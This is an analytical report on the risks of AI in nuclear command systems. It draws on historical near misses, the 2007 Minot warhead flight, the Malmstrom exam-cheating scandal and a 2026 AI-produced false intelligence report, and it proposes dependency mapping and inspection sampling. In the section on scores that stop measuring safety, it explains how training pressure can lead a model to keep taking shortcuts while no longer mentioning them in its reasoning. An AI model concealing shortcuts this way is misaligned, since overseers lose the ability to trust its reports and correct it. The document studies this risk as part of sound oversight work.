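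*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both sides from an engineer's point of view. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although Perrow rated manufacturing as much less complex and less tightly coupled.

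The high-reliability school made a similar mistake when it treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that skilled people kept safe. Leveson and colleagues argue that the system is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, since they can delay or divert aircraft.

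Leveson and colleagues argue that complexity and coupling come from a system's design rather than its industry. This is the most useful position for anyone installing AI because, if they are right, an engineer can examine and change both. They also explain that engineers don't loosen all coupling because a looser system is usually less efficient and may not do its job.

### Sagan's near misses

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear operations, including the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system, the 1968 bomber crash at Thule and the nuclear alert of 1973. Nuclear forces looked like a favorable case for the high-reliability school because they had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

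*Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) recounts one of the incidents from Sagan's book. When American forces went on alert in October 1962, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a routine test launch. Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on the other missiles at the test site, then launched the Atlas on its original schedule, during the crisis. The test crew and the alert crews each followed their own plans, but a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

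The Thule crash is an even better example of interactive complexity, because a bomber assigned to help prevent a false alarm could have caused one. The bomber was circling the Thule radar station in Greenland so that its crew could report, if the station went silent, whether an attack had destroyed the station or its communications had merely failed. The station also had sensors to detect a nuclear explosion. If the burning bomber had hit the station and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear yield, the radar would have gone dead, the sensors would have detected an explosion, and the bomber's crew would have stopped answering. All three signs would have pointed to a Soviet attack.

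Sagan concluded that such cases fit Perrow's theory better, and that individual good sense and luck had often prevented disaster when the organization's safeguards had failed. Blair called Sagan's book the most careful study of nuclear weapons safety yet written. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be read as proof that the system was well defended, since none ended in disaster. Neither side said in advance what safety record would disprove its view.

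The lack of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show that the risk is low either. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have both had nuclear weapons for about 77 years. If the risk was the same every year, the 3/p rule for trials without a failure rules out only a risk above about 4% a year. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes the same point with a turkey that expects to be fed on Thanksgiving because it has been fed every day before.

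The near misses are most useful for showing where failures could combine. At Vandenberg, two plans went ahead without anyone comparing them, and at Thule, three sources of warning could have failed from a single cause.

### How AI changes complexity and slack

AI can cause parts of the command system to fail together even when a wiring diagram shows no connection between them. Two warning centers may have separate computers, staff and power supplies, but if their contractors trained both classifiers on the same simulated attacks, both can misidentify a type of rocket missing from the simulator. Offices that never communicate can also make the same mistake if they share a language model. If ten offices use it, one bad update creates 45 pairs of offices that can fail in the same way.

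Models also take one another's output as input. One system raises an alert, a second includes it in a summary, and a third cites the summary, so a commander sees three reports that all come from one sensor. Analysts had this problem, called circular reporting, long before AI. A model makes it worse if it rewrites a report so thoroughly that nobody recognizes the original.

Speed couples the parts of a command system more tightly, because it leaves less time to catch an error before it spreads. While a report waits on someone's desk, a colleague who doubts it has time to phone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a February roundtable, reports one panelist's argument that delay can help calm a nuclear crisis because diplomacy between people is slower and more restrained than accelerated decision-making. The Pentagon's "AI-first"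 strategy favors speed instead.

AI can also find faults sooner, which may make up for the lost time. If someone is equally likely to notice an error in any minute, and takes T hours on average, the chance that nobody notices it within t hours is e^(−t/T).

| Time before the action | Average time to notice | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 5% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 61% |
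| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 5% |

If AI cuts the time before an action from six hours to one, the risk rises twelvefold unless people or software also detect errors six times as fast. A program office that advertises faster decisions should therefore have to show that errors will be detected faster too. Like any second check, the error detector needs its own data.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

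In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident on September 18, based on four unnamed sources. The incident involved two nuclear powers and a false claim about nuclear weapons, although it did not involve nuclear command.

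An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

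Commanders treated the report like any other. Military aircraft had already taken off and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had helped produce it, and found the mistake, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). They called off the operation before anyone boarded.

CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the original information, didn't respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, hadn't commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. According to The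 Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and in the wrong circumstances could have led to a wider conflict.

The most important missing fact is why officials took a second look. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nobody has explained how the error came to light. If a rule required the check, the case supports the high-reliability school, although the rule applied dangerously late. If the check happened because one officer had a hunch, the case belongs with Sagan's near misses.

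Either way, the error passed through several people who each acted reasonably on the information they had. A report of nuclear components on a ship in a war zone ought to worry a commander. The standard format made the error harder to catch because it removed the one clue that might have made a reader suspicious. Shanahan's proposal that analysts disclose their use of generative AI would have restored that clue with almost no extra work.

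Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it is unclear from the published accounts what other evidence the analyst looked at. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

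The boarding was prevented because a cargo ship is slow, so officials still had time to check after the aircraft had taken off. A land-based missile arrives in about half an hour, and officials would have only a few minutes of that for the same check.

### The proposed risk framework

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Schuler reports that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

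The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes such a standard for nuclear uses. It would test three things:

- **Confabulation**, or how often a model confidently makes things up, measured on data like the data it will see in service.
- **Human-AI interaction**, including automation bias, measured with real operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.
- **Information security**, measured by staging attacks on the model and its operators together.

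The analyst's chatbot might well have failed the confabulation test, and a realistic exercise might have shown that commanders don't ask where a well-formatted report came from. Testing tired operators is a particularly good idea because most model evaluations leave people out.

Under the proposal, U.S. Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. This would give the council more AI expertise, but Strategic Command would help write the framework, apply it and use the systems that pass. The Air Force's rules for checking critical software separate those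 roles more.

A larger weakness is that all three tests examine one AI system and its operators at a time. Two systems could each pass every test and still fail together because they share training data. The memo quotes General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command before Correll, as wanting research on cascading risks and unintended pathways, but none of its tests would find them. The roundtable came closer to addressing these risks by calling for incident reporting and for rules against "function creep", in which a tool approved for a safe job gradually takes on a more sensitive one. A command that adopts the framework should also map what its systems share.

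### Mapping the dependencies

Reviewers can map the connections by starting from an action that nobody can undo and working backward. For everything the decision-maker sees, they can list the sensor it came from, the data and models behind it, and the network, power and maintenance staff it relies on. It is better to trace each of the last 20 reports that reached the commander back to its raw data than to rely on official diagrams alone, which probably wouldn't show a chatbot that an analyst opens in another window. Rochlin and colleagues found that so little of an aircraft carrier's real routine was in writing that "the ship in operation is the only reliable 'manual'".

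A made-up warning center might produce this map:

| What the commander sees | Original evidence | Trained on | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alert | Satellites | Simulator A | None |
| Radar alert | Radars | Simulator A | None |
| Intelligence summary | Intercepts and recent alerts | Public and military text | Model M |
| "No sensor faults" | Satellite and radar readings | Public and military text | Model M |

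**Finding the shared sources.** One gap in Simulator A could produce all four of the commander's apparent signs of an attack. If the simulator left out a new kind of satellite launch, both alerts could be wrong together. The summary draws on recent alerts, so it may repeat the mistake as if it were new intelligence. Because the alerts and summary agree, Model M may then report, correctly, that the sensors are working.

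For every entry that appears more than once, the assessor should ask what the commander would see if that entry were wrong. This check is quick because it covers a short list of shared sources instead of 1.3 million combinations. It will miss unknown connections, such as when two companies train their models on the same web pages. Tests that count how often two components fail together can reveal some of these connections.

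**Exercises can test whether staff notice errors in time.** An assessor can plant a false report in an exercise without warning the staff, then record when somebody notices it and when the command would have done something irreversible. On the assumptions behind the earlier table, catching 95% of errors takes about three times the average time to notice one. If a missile warning leaves five minutes, the average can be no more than 100 seconds. To show with 95% confidence that the staff miss fewer than one error in 20, an assessor would need to plant about 60 and see all of them caught, and staff who expect planted errors will look harder than usual. A few exercises are still worth running, because even one error that goes unnoticed for an hour would show that the staff can't be relied on to catch errors within five minutes.

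Designers can add delay or separation. Delay works best just before the irreversible step. In the ship case, the command could have let the aircraft take off but forbidden any boarding until someone had compared the report with the original manifest. Similarly, SAC's bombers took off on a warning but turned back unless they received a further order. In missile warning, there may be no time for a delay, and adding one weakens the "always" requirement, so designers have to rely mostly on separation.

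For the made-up center, separation would mean training the radar classifier on a different simulator, keeping alerts out of the intelligence summary, and replacing Model M's fault report with ordinary code. Each change has a drawback. For example, a second simulator costs money, and a summary without the alerts is less complete. Commands will be tempted to choose convenience over separation, as Malmstrom did when it put two launch crews in one room.

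A check that seems separate can also rely on the same data as the system it checks. In February 2026, on the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system was the likely cause, though Maven's exact role is still in question. Palantir, which makes the system, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. That should catch a record whose date shows it is too old. But if the record is wrong and looks current, Maven could make the same mistake both times, so someone has to compare the record with a recent image or another source that Maven didn't use.

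Perrow would object that every added check is another part that can interact with the rest. That is a good reason to remove connections before adding safeguards. Leveson and colleagues likewise rank redundancy among the least effective ways to make a system safe, and prefer to eliminate the hazard. If the center doesn't need Model M to report on its sensors, removing the model takes a line off the map and leaves the commander with one fewer source of false confidence.

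## Preserving safety discipline over decades

Safeguards have to keep working long after their designers have left. In August 2007, the U.S. Air Force flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing it, because crews at two bases had gradually stopped doing checks that their predecessors had taken seriously.

### Six warheads that nobody missed

The Air Force was withdrawing a type of cruise missile from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Crews removed the warheads, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles about 1,400 miles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each B-52 carried 12 missiles on two pylons, one under each wing.

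Minot's maintenance staff changed the movement plan for August 30, replacing one of the pylons, G2203, with another whose parts were closer to expiring. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), they did not update the documents that crews used every day. One crew therefore prepared the new pylon, while another went to collect G2203, which still had its warheads.

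The Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007) lists five errors that followed.

| Required step | Responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect every pylon in the shelter | Storage team | They didn't examine them all |
| Wait for the inspection to finish before hooking up the trailer | Tow crew | They started during the inspection |
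| Confirm the payload before towing | Tow crew | They didn't |
| Look up the pylon's status in a database | Munitions control center | It approved the move without looking |
| Inspect all 12 missiles before takeoff | The B-52's radar navigator | The navigator checked one missile, on the other pylon |

The payload check is simple. An airman shines a flashlight through a small window in the missile and reads a label. *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (Raaberg, 2007) found that the shelter held five pylons and had been open for only 22 minutes when pylon G2203 left. The Defense Science Board thought a proper inspection should take about 45 minutes. The other pylon for the flight had two paper signs marking it as ready to ferry, and nobody asked why G2203 had none.

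One person did object, a maintenance chief who heard by telephone that the crew was collecting G2203 and insisted that her shop had never prepared it. A colleague checked another schedule and a whiteboard, decided the crew was right, and didn't call her back. But the whiteboard repeated the original mistake, because a supervisor had filled it in from notes taken at a meeting that used the uncorrected slides. The database would have shown the warheads at once, but the controller on duty said nobody had trained him to check it for these moves.

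According to times published by the U.S. Air Force, G2203 left its shelter at 9:12 a.m. on August 29 and spent the night on the parked bomber, which took off at 8:40 the next morning. Handlers at Barksdale, who followed the procedure, discovered the warheads at about 8:40 that evening. By then, the Air Force had not known where they were for roughly 35 and a half hours.

Officials told the press that the weapons had always been secure. But a general conceded at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the flight that Minot had not posted the extra guards a nuclear-armed aircraft requires (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008). The crew couldn't have armed the warheads, but in an emergency they could have jettisoned them without knowing what they were dropping.

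### How the checks wore away

Most of these shortcuts predated the flight. The Defense Science Board found that crews had started hooking up trailers during inspections to save time. Minot had once used several signs and a ring of orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. Bomber units had stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover, although missile units still did. Nobody above the wing had properly reviewed these changes. Some crews no longer thought that "verify" meant physically looking.

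B-52 and weapons crews also had little practice, and typically told the board that they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. The crew that flew the warheads had never touched a real nuclear cruise missile, and the navigator said that instructors had taught crews to check only a sample of the missiles.

Inspectors missed the decline. Minot had passed most of its major inspections since 1996. But an Air Force review found that units learned of some inspections as much as 18 months ahead, so commanders could put their best people forward. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who chaired the Defense Science Board's inquiry, told senators of the inspections that "the scope is too thin". Some readiness inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

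A small surprise test on entering shelters and checking missiles did better. A two-person crew at Minot failed it on June 25, 2007, and the sergeant on that crew was doing the same job on August 29. Raaberg calls this the only "sliver" of a trend in the inspection records, but that understates the result, because the test had identified the task that would go wrong and one of the people doing it two months early.

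### The shake-up of 2008

The Air Force removed seven leaders and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. It had also accidentally shipped ballistic missile parts to Taiwan in 2006, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Management panel recommends changes*. In both cases, people shipped a package without confirming what was inside.

The Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff resigned on June 5, 2008. That October, the Air Force announced a new Global Strike Command to take charge of all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government records.

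Three reviews of the flight had already produced 132 recommendations when Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked a former defense secretary, James Schlesinger, to lead a broader one. That review's first report found that the Air Force had given its nuclear mission lower priority as conventional work grew, according to Arms Control Today. The second found "a distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials throughout the Pentagon, although the Navy had done better, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009).

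### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

The next scandal emerged when investigators looking into illegal drugs found exam answers on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Air Force Global Strike Command first reported that one officer had sent answers to 16 others. By March 2014, an inquiry had confirmed 79 cases in a wing with about 200 missile officers.

Four officers were at the center of the cheating and sent answers by text message and photograph, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). One photograph showed a classified answer. The cheating may have begun in November 2011 and lasted two years. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 officers had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers but not received them,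 and five had known about the cheating but not reported it.

The pass mark was 90%, and General Stephen Wilson, who headed Global Strike Command, said none of the officers needed help to reach it. But they felt they had to score 100% every time, because commanders sometimes decided promotions by the scores alone.

That was an unreasonable standard even for very good officers. They took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. An officer with a 98% chance of answering any question correctly would pass 99.7% of the tests, but the chance of a perfect month would be 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%. Without cheating, this officer would fall short of the unofficial standard in about five months out of six and would look worse than colleagues who cheated.

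The inquiry blamed leaders who tried to eliminate all human error through constant testing and inspection. Fear of failure kept officers from admitting weaknesses and working on them. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes the inquiry's finding that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped weaker crew members. This made it harder to tell help from cheating.

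After the scandal broke, 472 missile officers from across the force retook the exam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* puts the pass rate at 95.6%, in line with past results. That is reassuring about what the officers knew, but it means the cheating had not shown up in the pass rate. The exams also did not reflect the state of the whole wing. In August 2013, while some of its officers were still sharing answers, the wing failed a nuclear surety inspection, as its commander acknowledged in Malmstrom Air Force Base's *341st Missile Wing commander issues statement on NSI results* (2013).

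### What changed after 2014

The Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's commanders for poor oversight, and the wing commander resigned. The Air Force also began recording test scores only as pass or fail. It planned to evaluate each crew member every 17 months, with written tests, a simulator session and an observed shift in the field.

The Air Force set aside $22 million in 2014 for repairs, launch centers and living conditions. For 2015 it requested $455 million for missile squadrons, helicopters and communications, and identified another $154 million in needs.

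In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the whole nuclear force, one internal and one external. Admiral John Harvey and General Welch led the external review (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015). Welch had investigated the Minot flight, and he had told the Senate in 2008 that the Pentagon had made corrections for earlier nuclear deficiencies, "but they didn't endure". The two reviews led to simpler rules for the Personnel Reliability Program.

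In May of that year, a maintenance team chief in Wyoming took a step that wasn't in the instructions and caused about $1.8 million in damage to a Minuteman missile, although Air Force Global Strike Command found that he had been properly trained. PBS's *Air Force fires 2 nuclear missile corps commanders* describes further dismissals.

There is little public evidence about results since then. Malmstrom's commander said in 2013 that publishing the details of an inspection would reveal too much to adversaries, so outsiders can't easily follow a unit's performance over time. There seems to be no public record of a second flight like the one from Minot. But by the rule for trials without a failure, 19 years without such a flight rules out only a yearly chance above about 15%.

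### What the inquiries agreed on and disputed

The inquiries all found that commanders didn't know how their crews really worked. Minot's officers left the daily work to sergeants, and Malmstrom's focused so much on test scores that they missed how crews were getting them.

General Newton called the Minot flight "an isolated incident" involving a limited number of airmen, while the Defense Science Board traced its causes back more than a decade. The board had the better case, because problems like untrained controllers and habitual spot checks develop over time.

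Wilson similarly said that the Malmstrom cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its center, but he also described a flawed culture across the missile force. Reporters asked how he could know that officers at other bases hadn't cheated. Investigators had questioned officers there but hadn't searched their phones, and they never interviewed the four, who had all hired lawyers, according to PBS. The claim that nobody cheated elsewhere therefore depends largely on officers' willingness to report themselves.

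The remedy was also disputed. The Defense Science Board wanted more generals and senior officials to work on nuclear matters full time. The most senior officer doing so on the Air Force's headquarters staff was a major general in 1990 but only a colonel in 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that the Schlesinger panel had gone beyond fixing problems and begun promoting nuclear weapons.

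Attention from senior leaders probably helps, but Malmstrom is a strong reason not to rely on it. The cheating happened in the missile force, which the Defense Science Board had praised in 2008 for staying "tightly focused" on its nuclear mission. Adding more checks would have helped at Minot, where crews had too few real ones. It would have made things worse at Malmstrom, where there were so many tests that passing them perfectly became crews' main goal.

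### Skills that fade behind a tool

AI could reproduce Minot's problem by taking over a check that people used to practice. Suppose a camera system reads the payload labels and catches 99 out of 100 wrong payloads, and the crew catches nine out of ten of those it misses. One wrong payload in 1,000 then gets through. After several years in which the camera finds nearly everything, the crew may catch only two out of ten of those it misses. Eight in 1,000 would then get through, even though the camera still works as well as it did when the Air Force certified it.

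A command can slow this decline by having crews work without the tool on perhaps one shift in ten. On the other shifts, crews can record their own answer before they see the tool's. Both practices take time, which the tool was usually meant to save, so the command should subtract that time from its estimate of the savings.

People can also ignore a good tool. At Minot, the database showed the correct information all morning, but staff did not act on it. The command therefore needs to track how often staff consult the tool, as well as how often it is right.

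### Scores that stop measuring safety

Training can put an AI model under pressure similar to that on Malmstrom's officers. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them. In both cases it would mention fewer shortcuts, which would look like an improvement.

In both cases, the pressure reduces the evidence of a problem. Malmstrom's officers cheated to hide gaps in their knowledge, and the model would disclose fewer of its shortcuts. The officers knew they were cheating, but training can have this effect on a model without anyone intending it, so it is harder to spot.

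Test scores used to decide whether to release a model can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which is wrong 1% of the time, and tests every version on 300 cases. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is about 63%, if their results are independent. If the developer releases a version with a perfect score, the test will appear to show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, although that version is no better than the others. The buyer should test the chosen version again on cases that were not used to choose it.

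A command can create the same problem by ranking its units on how few AI errors they report. It would do better to set a minimum standard for every unit and keep honest error reports out of promotion decisions.

### What an inspector should sample

No public American rule seems to specify how often to inspect an AI component once it is in nuclear service. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a component that supports planning or maintenance.

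| What to sample | How often |
|---|---|
| The weights, instructions, filters and thresholds, compared with the certified copy | Automatically at every start, and by an inspector once a month |
| Outputs from real work, traced back to the original evidence | Every day, at random |
| Outputs from rare, urgent or night-time cases | Every week, in addition to the random sample |
| Logs of how long staff spent on checks and which sources they opened | Every week |
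| Staff responses to planted errors, with the component on and off | Every month, without notice |
| A full exercise without the component | Twice a year, and after heavy staff turnover |

The exercise after staff turnover is included because Minot's munitions squadron had lost or replaced several key supervisors in the weeks before the flight. The logs are included because they take little effort to check. Minot's security log recorded when the shelter opened, and comparing it with the time a full inspection takes would have shown that the crew hadn't done one.

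The right size for the daily sample depends on how long the command can tolerate an unnoticed fault. Suppose an inspector checks ten outputs a day and recognizes every serious error among them.

| Share of outputs with a serious error | Days until the inspector has a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6 |
| 1% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 300 |

Taking a month to detect errors may be acceptable for maintenance advice that a mechanic checks anyway, but it would be far too long for missile warning. Finding a 1% error rate within a day would require checking about 300 outputs that day, so a warning component also needs automatic test cases running all the time.

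Surprise matters as much as frequency in inspections. An inspector should occasionally run the same test with and without notice, because the difference between the results shows how much of a unit's good performance comes from preparing for the test.

Finally, a failed surprise check should lead to more checks of the same task. After the failure at Minot in June 2007, testing every crew that opened shelters would have taken a few days, and the Air Force had nine weeks before the flight.
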